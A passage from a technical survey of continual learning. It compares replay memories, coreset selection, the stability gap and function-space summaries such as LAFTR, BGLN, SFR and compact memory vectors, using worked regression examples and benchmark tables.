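For a single task, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of available examples. It therefore rises once, when the learner moves to the next task and discards most of the data, and then stays the same. If the learner kept 200 of a task's 5,000 examples, the bound would become 25 times as large.

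The condition that $n_t$ be large enough is hard to meet because each task must keep more examples than the model has weights. For a ResNet-18, this means over 11 million examples per task. The benchmarks in this field store a few hundred. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to extend the theory to networks with more weights than examples. The guarantee is compatible with the lower bound of Chen and colleagues, since storing that many examples from every task makes the memory grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

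Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for distillation on stored examples. Their bound gives each task's error a quarter of the weight of the next task's, so an error five tasks back has about a thousandth of the weight of an error on the current task. They suggest that this partly reflects the limits of regularisation. But they chose the factor of four to stop the bound from growing exponentially and say the result may be improvable, so it does not show that distillation forgets at that rate.

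### Overfitting to the stored examples

A network that trains on the same few examples thousands of times can memorise them. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) studied how this affects the rest of the old task. They trained networks with a shared output head on Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and five tasks from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each training batch contained ten new and ten stored examples.

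They first compared the weights after task 1 with the weights after later tasks, measuring the loss at points along the straight line between them. The loss on task 1 rose steadily along the line, without a barrier in the middle. Replay therefore seems to keep the network in the low-loss region where task 1 left it, which helps explain why replay works. At the later weights, however, the loss on the stored examples was still zero, while the loss on task 1's test images had risen considerably.

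Verwimp and colleagues explain this by the path the weights take during training. When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored examples, so their gradients are close to zero and the new examples determine the direction of the updates. The weights move towards a solution for the new task until the gradients from the stored examples grow large enough to oppose the movement. They stop near the edge of the region where the loss on the stored examples is low. With a small memory, this edge is a poor estimate of the edge for the full data, so the weights may already be outside the region where the loss on the whole old task is low.

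If this is right, moving the weights back from the edge should help, even with no new information. Verwimp and colleagues tested this by adding up to 20 training steps on the memory alone after each task. The table shows final average accuracy (%) over five tasks by total number of stored examples.

| Benchmark | Training | 100 stored | 500 stored | 1,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Replay | 72.9 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
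| Split MNIST | With extra steps | 82.3 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Replay | 46.7 | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | With extra steps | 47.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet | Replay | 25.7 | 39.7 | 46.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet | With extra steps | 29.8 | 42.3 | 47.4 |

On Split MNIST with 100 stored images, a few extra steps recovered more than nine points of accuracy. The memory was the same, so that part of the loss came from where training stopped. On CIFAR-10, the extra steps gained about one point or less, which is within the variation between runs. Storing more images helped much more there, raising accuracy by 18 points between 100 and 500 images and by almost six more between 500 and 1,000.

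Overfitting to the memory is not always harmful. Chaudhry and colleagues found earlier that networks that memorised a tiny store of rotated digits still did better on the old task than networks without a store. They argued that the new task's data acts as a regulariser for the old task. Verwimp and colleagues accept this for closely related tasks, but argue that a dissimilar task pulls the network towards the edge. They also discuss GDumb, a deliberately simple method that stores a balanced set of examples and trains a new network on that set alone whenever it needs to make predictions. GDumb outperformed many continual-learning methods, which suggests that those methods made poor use of their stored examples.

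### Groups that random sampling misses

Reservoir sampling gives every past example the same chance of being in memory, so the memory resembles the past data on average. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) points out that small groups may then have no examples in memory at all. The size of the risk is easy to calculate. With 50,000 past examples and room for 200, each example has a 0.4% chance of being in memory. A group of 100 similar examples is missing entirely with probability

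$$(1-0.004)^{100}\approx 0.67 .$$

A group of 500 has about a 13% chance of having no examples in memory. If the memory held 5,000 examples, a group of 100 would have about ten of them, and the chance of having none would be negligible.

Storing the same number of examples from each class protects rare classes, but it does little for an unlabelled group within a class, such as sevens written with a crossbar. If all the stored sevens are plain, the output penalty does not directly constrain the predictions for crossed ones. Average test accuracy would barely show the problem, because a group that makes up 1% of the test images can lower it by at most one percentage point. These calculations give the chance that a group is missing from memory, but not how much accuracy the group would then lose, which depends on how closely the network's outputs for that group are linked to its outputs for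 the stored examples.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

A selection rule can try to pick examples that together produce the same gradient as the full data. Such a subset is called a coreset. Tiwari, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *GCR*, choose $K$ examples $X$ from a pool $D$, and a weight $a_i\ge 0$ for each, to minimise

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i\in D}\nabla\ell_i(w)-\sum_{i\in X}a_i\nabla\ell_i(w)\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i\in X}a_i^2 .$$

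Here $w$ is the network's current weights, and $\ell_i$ is the loss that replay will use on example $i$. The last term discourages large values of $a_i$, which could make the network overfit to a few examples. Trying every subset would take too long, so a greedy algorithm builds the subset gradually and adjusts the $a_i$ as it goes. It picks the same number of examples from each class. After each task, it selects from a pool containing the old memory, with its existing $a_i$, and examples from the new task. The rest of the old data is no longer in the pool, so any error in the previous selection carries over.

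The earlier three-input regression shows the appeal of this rule and its main weakness, which is that a subset that matches the full gradient well at one setting of the weights can fail at another. The past inputs were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the old weights were (1, 1), and the loss penalised changes in the old outputs. At the new weights (1, 0), the full gradient is (−1, −2). The best single example to keep is (1, 1) with $a=1.5$, which gives (−1.5, −1.5). At the new weights (2, 0), the full gradient is (1, −1), but the output for (1, 1) is the same as it was under the old weights, so its gradient is zero whatever the value of $a$.

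*Gradient-matching coresets for continual learning* (Balles, Zappella and Archambeau, 2021) defines the matching error over a distribution of weights. This should make the choice of examples less dependent on one setting of the weights, although the distribution may still miss the weights that training reaches.

Tiwari and colleagues report gains of two to four points over the best earlier methods when the learner can train repeatedly on each task, and up to five when it can use the data only once. On Split CIFAR-100, their selection method beat reservoir sampling with 200, 500 and 2,000 stored examples, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. The gains over earlier methods do not come from selection alone, because the complete system also uses the stored outputs of Dark Experience Replay and a loss that draws examples of the same class together.

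*Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) compares selection rules more directly. Its method was often better than reservoir sampling, and never worse at any memory size, on both balanced and imbalanced data. Reservoir sampling was the strongest of the other rules compared.

It is hard to do much better than random selection. Peng and colleagues report that random and reservoir sampling work very well in practice. The benefit of careful selection in FROMP shrank as the memory grew, and Rudner and colleagues found random examples about as good as any rule for S-FSVI. Selection seems most useful when there is room for only a few examples per class, because a random draw may then be unrepresentative. In experiments by Verwimp and colleagues on Split CIFAR-10, increasing the memory from 100 to 500 random examples gave an improvement of 18 points. Where storage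 allows, keeping more random examples may help more than carefully selecting a smaller set.

### Protecting a region instead of storing examples

Khilar (2026), in *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem*, checks the old outputs without storing any old inputs. The method, Stefan-CL, is named after a physics problem about how the boundary between ice and water moves during freezing. A second, smaller network learns a function $\phi(x)$ that estimates the distance from an input $x$ to the boundary of the region that earlier tasks covered. The estimate is negative inside the region and positive outside.

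During a new task, the method draws random points $x_j$ from the whole input space and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_j h_j\,\|f_w(x_j)-f_{w_A}(x_j)\|^2}{\sum_j h_j},\qquad h_j=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\mathrm{erf}\frac{\phi(x_j)}{\epsilon}\Bigr).$$

The function $\mathrm{erf}$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so $h_j$ is close to 1 well inside the region and close to 0 well outside, and $\epsilon$ sets the width of the transition. The method resembles Robins's pseudorehearsal, except that random points count only where earlier data lay. When a task ends, the boundary moves outward wherever the task's data lies beyond it, at a speed controlled by a constant $L$. With a large $L$, the boundary lags behind the data, so the method protects less and the network learns new tasks more easily.

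Khilar tested this on five tasks made of points in a plane. Each task's points formed a ring around the previous task's points, and the labelling rule rotated from ring to ring.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 70.1 | 24.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 71.6 | 28.7 |
| Stefan-CL | 92.3 | 2.1 |
| Replay, 200 examples per task | 94.0 | 5.6 |
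| Joint training | 95 | – |

Khilar says the method matches replay. It forgets less than replay, but its accuracy is 1.7 points lower, about four times the standard deviation between runs. The comparison omits FROMP, which Khilar names as perhaps the closest published method. In another test, the old data formed two separate regions that were supposed to grow and merge, but the protected area shrank to nothing.

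The larger obstacle is the number of dimensions. A few thousand random points cover a disc in the plane quite densely, but random images almost never resemble digits, so hardly any would fall inside the region even if the boundary were right. Pseudorehearsal has the same problem. Khilar proposes drawing the boundary in a network's learned features instead, but those features change during training. These results do not yet show that the method could replace stored photographs.

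### Forgetting with all the data in memory

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested whether missing data fully explains forgetting. They used full replay, in which the network trains on all the data from every task so far. They measured accuracy on held-out test images after every training step, rather than only at the end of each task, as most studies do. One of their benchmarks, Domain CIFAR, divides CIFAR-100 into five tasks. The network always chooses among the same 20 broad categories, such as types of vehicle, but each task shows a different member of each category.

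Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply whenever a new task began, then recovered. Researchers call this temporary loss the stability gap. A larger memory or a better choice of examples could not have removed it, because the full data was available throughout.

The two-weight model from the earlier sections behaves in the same way. The old input A = (1, 1) has target 2, the new input B = (1, 0) has target 0, and the model trains on both together, starting at the weights (1, 1). It already fits A, so the gradient from A is zero and the first step follows B alone, which lowers the first weight and with it the prediction for A. With small steps, that prediction falls to about 1.73 before the growing error on A reverses the fall, and training ends at (0, 2), where both predictions are right. The drop was avoidable, because the prediction for A stays at 2 along the straight line from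 (1, 1) to (0, 2).

Deep networks also seem to have such paths, though ordinary training does not follow them. Hess and colleagues cite evidence that a path of low loss on the old task connects the old weights to the joint solution, and Verwimp and colleagues found the same for replay.

The next table compares replay from a small memory with full replay. The small memory held 100 examples per class, except on the first two benchmarks, where it held 100 per class for each task. The lowest accuracy is each task's worst accuracy during training, averaged over tasks.

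| Benchmark | Small memory: lowest (%) | Small memory: final (%) | Full replay: lowest (%) | Full replay: final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Domain CIFAR | 33.2 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 8.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 28.1 |

The two columns of final accuracy differ by 4 to 11 points, which is a rough estimate of the lasting loss from omitting examples because full replay also processed more old examples at each step. The temporary loss is a separate effect, since it also appears with full replay, and its size is harder to read from the table. When the network saw each photograph only once, its lowest accuracy was again far below its final accuracy, but the curves showed no clear drop at the start of a task. The stability gap therefore also depends on the training conditions.

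Hess and colleagues then tried to change the path while keeping the data the same. Let $g$ be the gradient of the combined loss and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on old examples. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that their inner product is negative, one can remove the conflict by using

$$g-\frac{g^\top g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{old}}}\,g_{\text{old}} .$$

This rule comes from A-GEM, a version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory that needs less computation. The original method instead checks for conflicts with each old task separately. The temporary forgetting is real, but neither rule solves it in general. In experiments that Hess and colleagues registered in advance, along with their predictions, the A-GEM rule made almost no difference. The original rule raised the final accuracy of replay on Rotated MNIST from 91.9% to 93.7%, but lowered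 it from 48.6% to 23.9% on Domain CIFAR and from 22.8% to 7.1% on Split CIFAR-100.

The training schedule can also affect final accuracy, even when all past data is kept. With full replay and the A-GEM rule on Split CIFAR-100, about ten passes over each task in batches of 128 gave a final accuracy of 32.5%, while a single pass in batches of ten, with a lower learning rate, gave 41.4%. This nine-point difference is about as large as the one between full replay and the small memory. On Domain CIFAR the longer training did slightly better, so neither schedule is best in general.

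### Storage and computation

Hess and colleagues note that experiments usually limit storage, computation or both, and that either limit can rule out replaying all the old data. On the common benchmarks, the storage limit is largely artificial. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, roughly three and a half times as much as the weights of a ResNet-18.

A larger memory need not slow training, either. Ordinary replay draws a small random batch from memory at each step, so a step takes the same amount of compute with 200 stored images as with 50,000. Hess and colleagues' version of full replay took more compute because it drew a separate batch from every earlier task. By the tenth task, each step processed ten batches, compared with two for replay from the small memory.

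A company that is allowed to keep its data is therefore often limited by computation rather than storage, and has to choose how many old examples to process and in what order. When privacy rules or lost access make the old data unavailable, extra computation can still get more out of the stored examples, as Verwimp and colleagues' additional steps did on Split MNIST, but it cannot recover what the discarded examples would have added.

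## Summaries that draw on all past data, 2023 to 2025

Before a learner discards its old examples, it can summarise them. The simplest summary is a running sum. In a linear model, a weight change $\delta$ changes the output on an input with features $\phi_i$ by $\phi_i^\top\delta$, so the total squared change over all past inputs is

$$\sum_i(\phi_i^\top\delta)^2=\delta^\top\Bigl(\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Bigr)\delta .$$

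The learner can add each example's $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to the matrix in brackets and then delete the example. The matrix stays the same size however many examples go into it. For the three inputs of the earlier regression, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

For a deep network, the matching matrix would have a row for every weight, and it would describe only small weight changes. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only the diagonal of this matrix. Three methods from 2023 to 2025 keep more. One stores statistics of the inputs and of the network's activity, another stores a few real inputs and a matrix computed from all the data, and the third stores artificial vectors.

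### Linearising the activations instead of the weights

EWC and its relatives treat the outputs as linear in all the weights at once. Dhawan and colleagues linearise only the activation functions, a method they call the Linearized Activation Function Trick (LAFTR).

Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies the activations $v$ from the layer below by a weight matrix $W$ and adds offsets $b$ to get $s=Wv+b$. It then applies an activation function to $s$. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so each unit works like a gate that is either open or closed.

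Let the subscript 0 mark the old network and 1 the new one, and let $\Delta$ mean new minus old. Subtracting the old layer's equation from the new layer's gives, without any approximation,

$$\Delta s=W_1\,\Delta v+(W_1-W_0)\,v_0+(b_1-b_0) .$$

The approximation comes at the activation function, which produces the activations $v^{\text{next}}$ that enter the next layer:

$$\Delta v^{\text{next}}\approx m\odot\Delta s .$$

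Here $m$ is 1 for each unit whose gate was open in the old network and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. Both networks receive the same input, so $\Delta v$ starts at zero. Applying the two equations layer by layer gives the change in the final outputs, $\Delta z$.

A network with one unit in each of two layers shows the difference between the two kinds of linearisation. Suppose its gate is open, so it computes $w_2w_1x$. If the input is 1 and both weights rise from 1 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3. A linear approximation in the weights adds the separate effects of the two increases and gives a change of 2. In LAFTR, the first layer changes by 1 and the second by $2\cdot1+1\cdot1=3$, which is exact.

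LAFTR goes wrong only when a gate opens or closes. If $s$ rises from −0.5 to 1, the unit's activation rises from 0 to 1, but LAFTR predicts no change because the gate was closed in the old network.

Dhawan and colleagues compared both kinds of linearisation on pairs of networks trained on Split CIFAR, using the same stored images for both. The LAFTR estimates had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true function-space distance, compared with 0.86 for linearisation in the weights. The advantage grew with network depth, as expected if it comes from products of weights in different layers.

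### Replacing the inputs with statistics

LAFTR as described still needs old inputs to start the calculation and to find which gates are open. A version called the Bernoulli Gated Linear Network (BGLN) replaces these inputs with statistics. While a task's data is available, the learner records the mean and covariance of the inputs and, for each unit, the fraction $\mu$ of inputs that open its gate. It stores these statistics with the old weights and discards the data.

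The mean and covariance are enough because the penalty is a squared distance:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\tfrac12\|\Delta z\|^2\bigr]=\tfrac12\bigl\|\mathbb E[\Delta z]\bigr\|^2+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta z)\bigr).$$

If the gates are fixed, $\Delta z$ depends linearly on the input, so its mean and covariance can be computed from those of the input. In the three-input regression, the inputs have mean (2/3, 2/3), each feature has variance 2/9, and the covariance between the features is −1/9. If the weights move from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the output change has mean −2/3 and variance 2/9. The average squared change is therefore 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, the same as the average computed directly from the three changes, 0, −1 and −1.

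BGLN comes in two forms. The deterministic one passes means and covariances through the network. For the means, the equations are

$$\mathbb E[\Delta s]=W_1\,\mathbb E[\Delta v]+(W_1-W_0)\,\mathbb E[v_0]+(b_1-b_0),\qquad \mathbb E[\Delta v^{\text{next}}]=\mu\odot\mathbb E[\Delta s] .$$

Similar equations give the covariances, assuming that the old activations and their changes are uncorrelated. The other form draws an input from a Gaussian with the stored mean and covariance, opens each gate with its recorded probability, and applies the LAFTR equations. Each draw gives one estimate of the penalty, and training averages many of these estimates.

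Dhawan and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, which draws random inputs in the same way but runs the old network on them to find which gates open. It resembles the pseudorehearsal that Robins proposed in 1995, except that the random inputs share the mean and covariance of the old data.

Every old example affects these statistics, but they omit much of the data's structure. A Gaussian fitted to photographs produces coloured blur with no recognisable objects. The gate frequencies also omit how units depend on one another. Suppose half the images are bright and half are dark, and one unit opens only for the bright images and another only for the dark ones. The two gates are never open together, but independent random gates with the same frequencies would both be open a quarter of the time. Keeping separate statistics for each class reduces both problems, because images within a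 class are more alike.

### Results on Split CIFAR

The next table uses the six-task Split CIFAR benchmark from the FROMP experiments, where each task has its own output head. S-FSVI is Rudner and colleagues' function-space variational method.

| Method | Stored images per task | Accuracy (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | none | 71.6 | – |
| BGLN | none | 74.3 | −5.5 |
| LAFTR, random inputs | none | 75.6 | −1.9 |
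| BGLN, statistics per class | none | 77.8 | −1.8 |
| FROMP | 200 | 76.2 | −2.6 |
| S-FSVI | 200 | 77.6 | −2.5 |
| Linearisation in the weights | 200 | 77.6 | −2.0 |
| LAFTR, real images | 200 | 78.3 | −0.7 |

The best version without stored images reached 77.78%, six points above EWC and level with S-FSVI, whose accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between runs. However, it was one of several versions, and the result depends on which measure of change the penalty uses. BGLN with statistics per class scored 77.8% with squared differences between class probabilities, but only 74.0% with the KL divergence.

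LAFTR did better with 100 or more real images per task than with random images, so the statistics lose some useful information. Its accuracy was 75.6% with random images, compared with 73.3% with 20 real images per task, 75.6% with 50, 76.7% with 100 and 78.3% with 200. In this test, the mean and covariance of all the images in a task were about as useful as 50 of the images themselves.

On Split and Permuted MNIST, the best versions of BGLN reached 99.8% and 97.0%, compared with 99.5% and 95.8% for S-FSVI. These results are weaker evidence about the quality of the summary, since S-FSVI did equally well on Split MNIST with separate heads without any memory.

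### When the statistics take more memory than a subset

For images with $d$ pixel values, the mean has $d$ entries and the covariance matrix has $d^2$, so storing both takes as much space as $d+1$ images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the statistics for one task take the space of 3,073 images, although they performed about as well as 50 stored images.

Dhawan and colleagues report large memory savings, but they compare LAFTR with methods that store two numbers per weight, a subset of inputs, and a kernel matrix covering every stored input and every class. With ten classes per task and a subset of 200 inputs, LAFTR needs 66% less memory than these methods when each input has 1,000 values, 24% less at 2,000, and 44% more at 3,000. With a subset of 250, it needs 8% more at 3,000 values. With 50 classes, it needs at least 90% less, because the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number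 of classes.

This comparison favours LAFTR. A learner that has kept the inputs can recompute the kernel matrix, and Dark Experience Replay (DER) does not use one. Without the kernel matrix and the weights, the choice on CIFAR is between 200 images and the space taken up by 3,073 images.

The best-scoring version needs far more storage, because it keeps a covariance matrix for each class. By Dhawan and colleagues' formula, ten classes of CIFAR images take about 94 million numbers, while the complete training set for ten CIFAR-100 classes has 5,000 images, or about 15 million numbers. Covariance matrices are symmetric, so only half of each needs to be stored, but the statistics are still about three times as large as the data they replace. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, each class's matrix would have about 23 billion entries. On photographs, this version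 is therefore useful when rules forbid keeping the images, but it does not save storage.

A more compact version stores only the mean and variance of each pixel, without the covariances, which takes the space of two images per task. It worked almost as well on MNIST, where its deterministic form scored 99.6% on the split tasks and 95.0% on the permuted ones.

The full covariance is also small when the inputs have few features. Dhawan and colleagues used BGLN to estimate how a network would change if one training example were removed. This calculation has to hold the outputs on all the other examples nearly constant. On five regression datasets with about ten input features, the estimates had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with those from the full training set. With EWC in place of BGLN, the correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.97.

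### SFR: a few inputs that carry a sum over all the data

Sparse Function-space Representation (SFR), from Scannell and colleagues, keeps real inputs but stores with them a matrix to which every example has contributed. It starts, as FROMP does, by turning the trained network into a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from the Jacobians. It then computes two numbers for every training example, called dual parameters:

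$$\hat\alpha_i=-\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial f},\qquad \hat\beta_i=\frac{\partial^2\ell_i}{\partial f^2}.$$

For a two-class classifier, $\hat\alpha_i$ is the label minus the predicted probability $p_i$, and $\hat\beta_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, the score that FROMP uses to choose its memorable examples. $\hat\beta_i$ measures the curvature of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output there.

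SFR then picks $M$ training inputs $Z$ at random as inducing inputs and adds up, over all $N$ examples,

$$\alpha_u=\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_{Zi}\,\hat\alpha_i,\qquad B_u=\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_{Zi}\,\hat\beta_i\,k_{Zi}^\top ,$$

where $k_{Zi}$ lists the kernel values between example $i$ and each inducing input. Predictions from the Gaussian process use both sums, while the penalty for continual learning uses only $B_u$. When a task ends, the memory receives the inducing inputs, the network's outputs on them, and the matrix $K_{ZZ}^{-1}B_uK_{ZZ}^{-1}$. During later tasks, the network pays for each earlier one

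$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\Delta_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}B_uK_{ZZ}^{-1}\Delta_Z ,$$

where $\Delta_Z$ is the change in the outputs on the inducing inputs since that task ended.

Substituting the definition of $B_u$ makes the penalty easier to interpret. With $c_i=K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zi}$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\beta_i\,\bigl(c_i^\top\Delta_Z\bigr)^2 .$$

The quantity $c_i^\top\Delta_Z$ is the Gaussian process's best estimate of the output change at example $i$, given the changes at the inducing inputs. The penalty therefore covers every old example, including the deleted ones, but uses this estimate instead of the actual change.

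In the three-input regression, suppose the only inducing input is (1, 1). SFR then estimates the change in output at each of the other two inputs as half the change at (1, 1), so the penalty gives the squared change at (1, 1) a total weight of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. At the new weights (1, 0), the penalty's gradient is (−1.5, −1.5). This is closer to the true gradient of (−1, −2) than the (−1, −1) from the plain output penalty on the same stored input. Gradient matching also gave a weight of 1.5 earlier, but SFR gets it without needing to know in advance how training would change the weights. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as inducing inputs, the estimates are exact, and the penalty's gradient is (−0.5, −1), which is the true gradient divided by $M=2$. SFR also multiplies the penalty by an adjustable strength, which can offset this factor.

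SFR cannot detect a change that leaves all stored outputs the same. With (1, 1) as its only inducing input, it misses the move to (2, 0), as gradient matching did. In a deep network, the estimates also become less accurate over time, because SFR computes the kernel at the end of each task and later training changes the Jacobians.

### SFR against a Gaussian process fitted to a subset

The alternative is to fit the Gaussian process to only the $M$ stored examples, which leaves the others out of both sums. Scannell and colleagues compared the two approaches on image classification, using convolutional networks. The table gives test accuracy (%). Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

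| Dataset | Original network | Subset, 2,048 inputs | SFR, 2,048 inputs | Subset, 3,200 inputs | SFR, 3,200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.0 | 77.3 | 91.7 | 82.5 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 78.4 | 69.8 | 78.5 |

SFR nearly matches the original network on one dataset and slightly exceeds it on the other, while the subset loses 7 to 15 points. Adding more than a thousand inputs helps the subset but makes almost no difference to SFR.

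An earlier workshop paper, *Sparse Function-space Representation of Neural Networks* (Scannell, Mereu and colleagues, 2023), isolates the effect more cleanly because both methods used the same inducing inputs. With 20% of each dataset kept, SFR had a lower classification loss than the subset on all eight small classification datasets tested, by 0.03 to 0.21. Its predictions also deteriorated much more slowly as the share of stored inputs was reduced from 100% to 1%.

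In these tests the Gaussian process has to make the predictions itself, which is hard to do from a subset of the data. A continual learner predicts with its network and uses the Gaussian process only to determine which changes to penalise. FROMP's variance for each weight includes a contribution from every example, although Scannell and colleagues describe FROMP as ignoring the data outside its subset. Unlike FROMP, SFR also records, in $B_u$, how changes at different stored inputs jointly affect predictions on the rest of the data.

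### SFR in continual learning

Scannell and colleagues tested the penalty with one shared output head, which is harder than using a separate head for each task. The last row of the table shows a version of SFR that replaces the matrix with the identity, so it adds up the squared output changes on the stored inputs.

| Method | Split MNIST, 40 per task (%) | Split MNIST, 200 per task (%) | Split Fashion-MNIST, 200 per task (%) | Permuted MNIST, 200 per task (%) |
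|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 85.3 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| FROMP | 75.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 94.9 |
| S-FSVI | 84.5 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 95.8 |
| SFR | 89.2 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 95.6 |
| SFR without the matrix | 87.5 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 95.0 |

SFR scores highest on Split MNIST, ties with DER on Fashion MNIST and scores just below S-FSVI on Permuted MNIST. DER's 93.1% on Permuted MNIST may be a copying error, since the paper lists the same mean and spread for variational continual learning.

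The last two rows show how much the deleted examples contribute. The matrix adds 1.7 points with 40 inputs per task, but only 0.5 to 0.8 points with 200. That accounts for nearly all of SFR's small lead over FROMP on Permuted MNIST. On the other two benchmarks, most of the lead remains without the matrix. SFR then beats FROMP by 12 points on Split MNIST with 40 inputs and by four with 200, and by more than two on the clothing pictures. One difference is that SFR compares outputs with those from the end of each task, while FROMP refreshes its targets before every new task, so its targets include any drift that has already occurred. The experiments did not test whether this explains the gap.

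The matrix also takes up memory. SFR stores one for each class it has seen and uses the identity matrix for the rest, because a kernel means little for an output with no training data yet. With 200 inducing inputs, each matrix has 40,000 entries, as many numbers as 51 MNIST images. With 40 inputs, where the matrix helps more, it has only 1,600, or about two images. With 200 inputs, using the same space for extra images might help more, but Scannell and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of inputs, not at equal storage.

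### Memory vectors that need not be examples

The K-prior of Khan and Swaroop compares old and new predictions at stored inputs, and uses no labels there. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) takes advantage of this by storing vectors that need not correspond to any example. The method works with fixed features. Its memory consists of vectors $u_k$ of length 1, each with a weight $\omega_k$, and the penalty is

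$$K(w)=\frac{\delta}{2}\|w-w_*\|^2+\sum_k\omega_k\,\ell\bigl(h(u_k^\top w_*),\,h(u_k^\top w)\bigr).$$

For linear regression there is a perfect choice of memory. Any sum of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ can be rewritten as

$$\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top=\sum_k s_k^2\,u_ku_k^\top ,$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another. They are the left singular vectors of the matrix whose columns are the features of the old inputs, and the $s_k$ are its singular values. Storing the $u_k$ with weights $s_k^2$ gives exactly the same gradient as storing all the inputs. (The paper's theorem sets the weights to the singular values themselves, but its own formula for the curvature requires the squares.)

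In the three-input example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1 by dividing by $\sqrt2$, with weights 3 and 1. Suppose the weights of the model move from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a change of (0, −1). The output on the first memory vector changes by $-1/\sqrt2$ and on the second by $+1/\sqrt2$. The gradient is

$$3\cdot\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}+1\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2}=(-1.5,-1.5)+(0.5,-0.5)=(-1,-2),$$

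exactly the gradient of the full past loss. The first vector alone would give (−1.5, −1.5), the same as SFR with its single inducing input. The second supplies the missing part, although (1, −1) was never among the inputs.

These two vectors also work for every other weight change. At (2, 0), where a single stored example failed, they give the correct gradient of (1, −1). They would be enough even for a million old inputs, because inputs with two features can vary in only two directions. In general, the memory needs at most as many vectors as there are features.

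### Updating the memory by Hessian matching

Computing the singular vectors directly would require all the old data at once. Instead, the method updates the memory after each task. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and for linear regression it is the sum of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, plus a constant on the diagonal from the weight penalty. If the columns of $U_t$ are the current memory vectors, $\Omega_t$ is the diagonal matrix of their weights and $\Phi_{t+1}$ contains the new task's features, the learner looks for a new memory with

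$$U_{t+1}\Omega_{t+1}U_{t+1}^\top+\epsilon I\approx\Phi_{t+1}\Phi_{t+1}^\top+U_t\Omega_tU_t^\top .$$

The old memory represents all the data from before the new task, and $\epsilon$ allows for a small error. Matching gradients would not be enough, because a gradient has only one number per weight and cannot determine a whole set of vectors.

In the running example, suppose the new task has the single input (0, 1). This adds 1 to the lower right entry, so the matrix now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular directions are about (0.53, 0.85) and (0.85, −0.53), with weights of about 3.62 and 1.38. The memory still holds two vectors, although four inputs have gone into it.

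With a limited memory, the learner has to drop some directions. The obvious approach keeps those with the largest weights. The researchers instead use probabilistic principal component analysis, which treats the new features and the old memory vectors as random combinations of a few unknown vectors plus noise. Their method alternates between estimating the combinations and improving the estimates of the unknown vectors. They compared the two approaches using linear regression on the raw pixels of Split MNIST. With ten vectors per task, their method gave 69.7% accuracy and the obvious approach 63.9%. With 320, their method gave 81.5% and the obvious approach 82.8%. Joint training gave 84.9%.

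For classification, an exact match is no longer guaranteed. In logistic regression, each example's term in the Hessian is multiplied by $p_i(1-p_i)$, which changes with the model's weights. A memory of singular vectors could still reproduce the gradient, but only if the weights $\omega_k$ changed during training, and computing those changes would require every old example. The method therefore matches the Hessian only at the model weights reached at the end of each task, then keeps the $\omega_k$ fixed. With more than two classes, it also sums the curvature over the classes and ignores the terms that link one class to another.

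### Results with frozen features

The main test divided the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs into ten tasks of 100 classes each. A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, turned each photograph into 768 features. The transformer stayed frozen, and only a logistic regression on those features was trained.

| Method | Memory (% of the data) | Accuracy (%) |
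|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.3 | 30 |
| Compact memory | 0.3 | 60 |
| Compact memory | 2 | 74 |
| Joint training | 100 | 77.6 |

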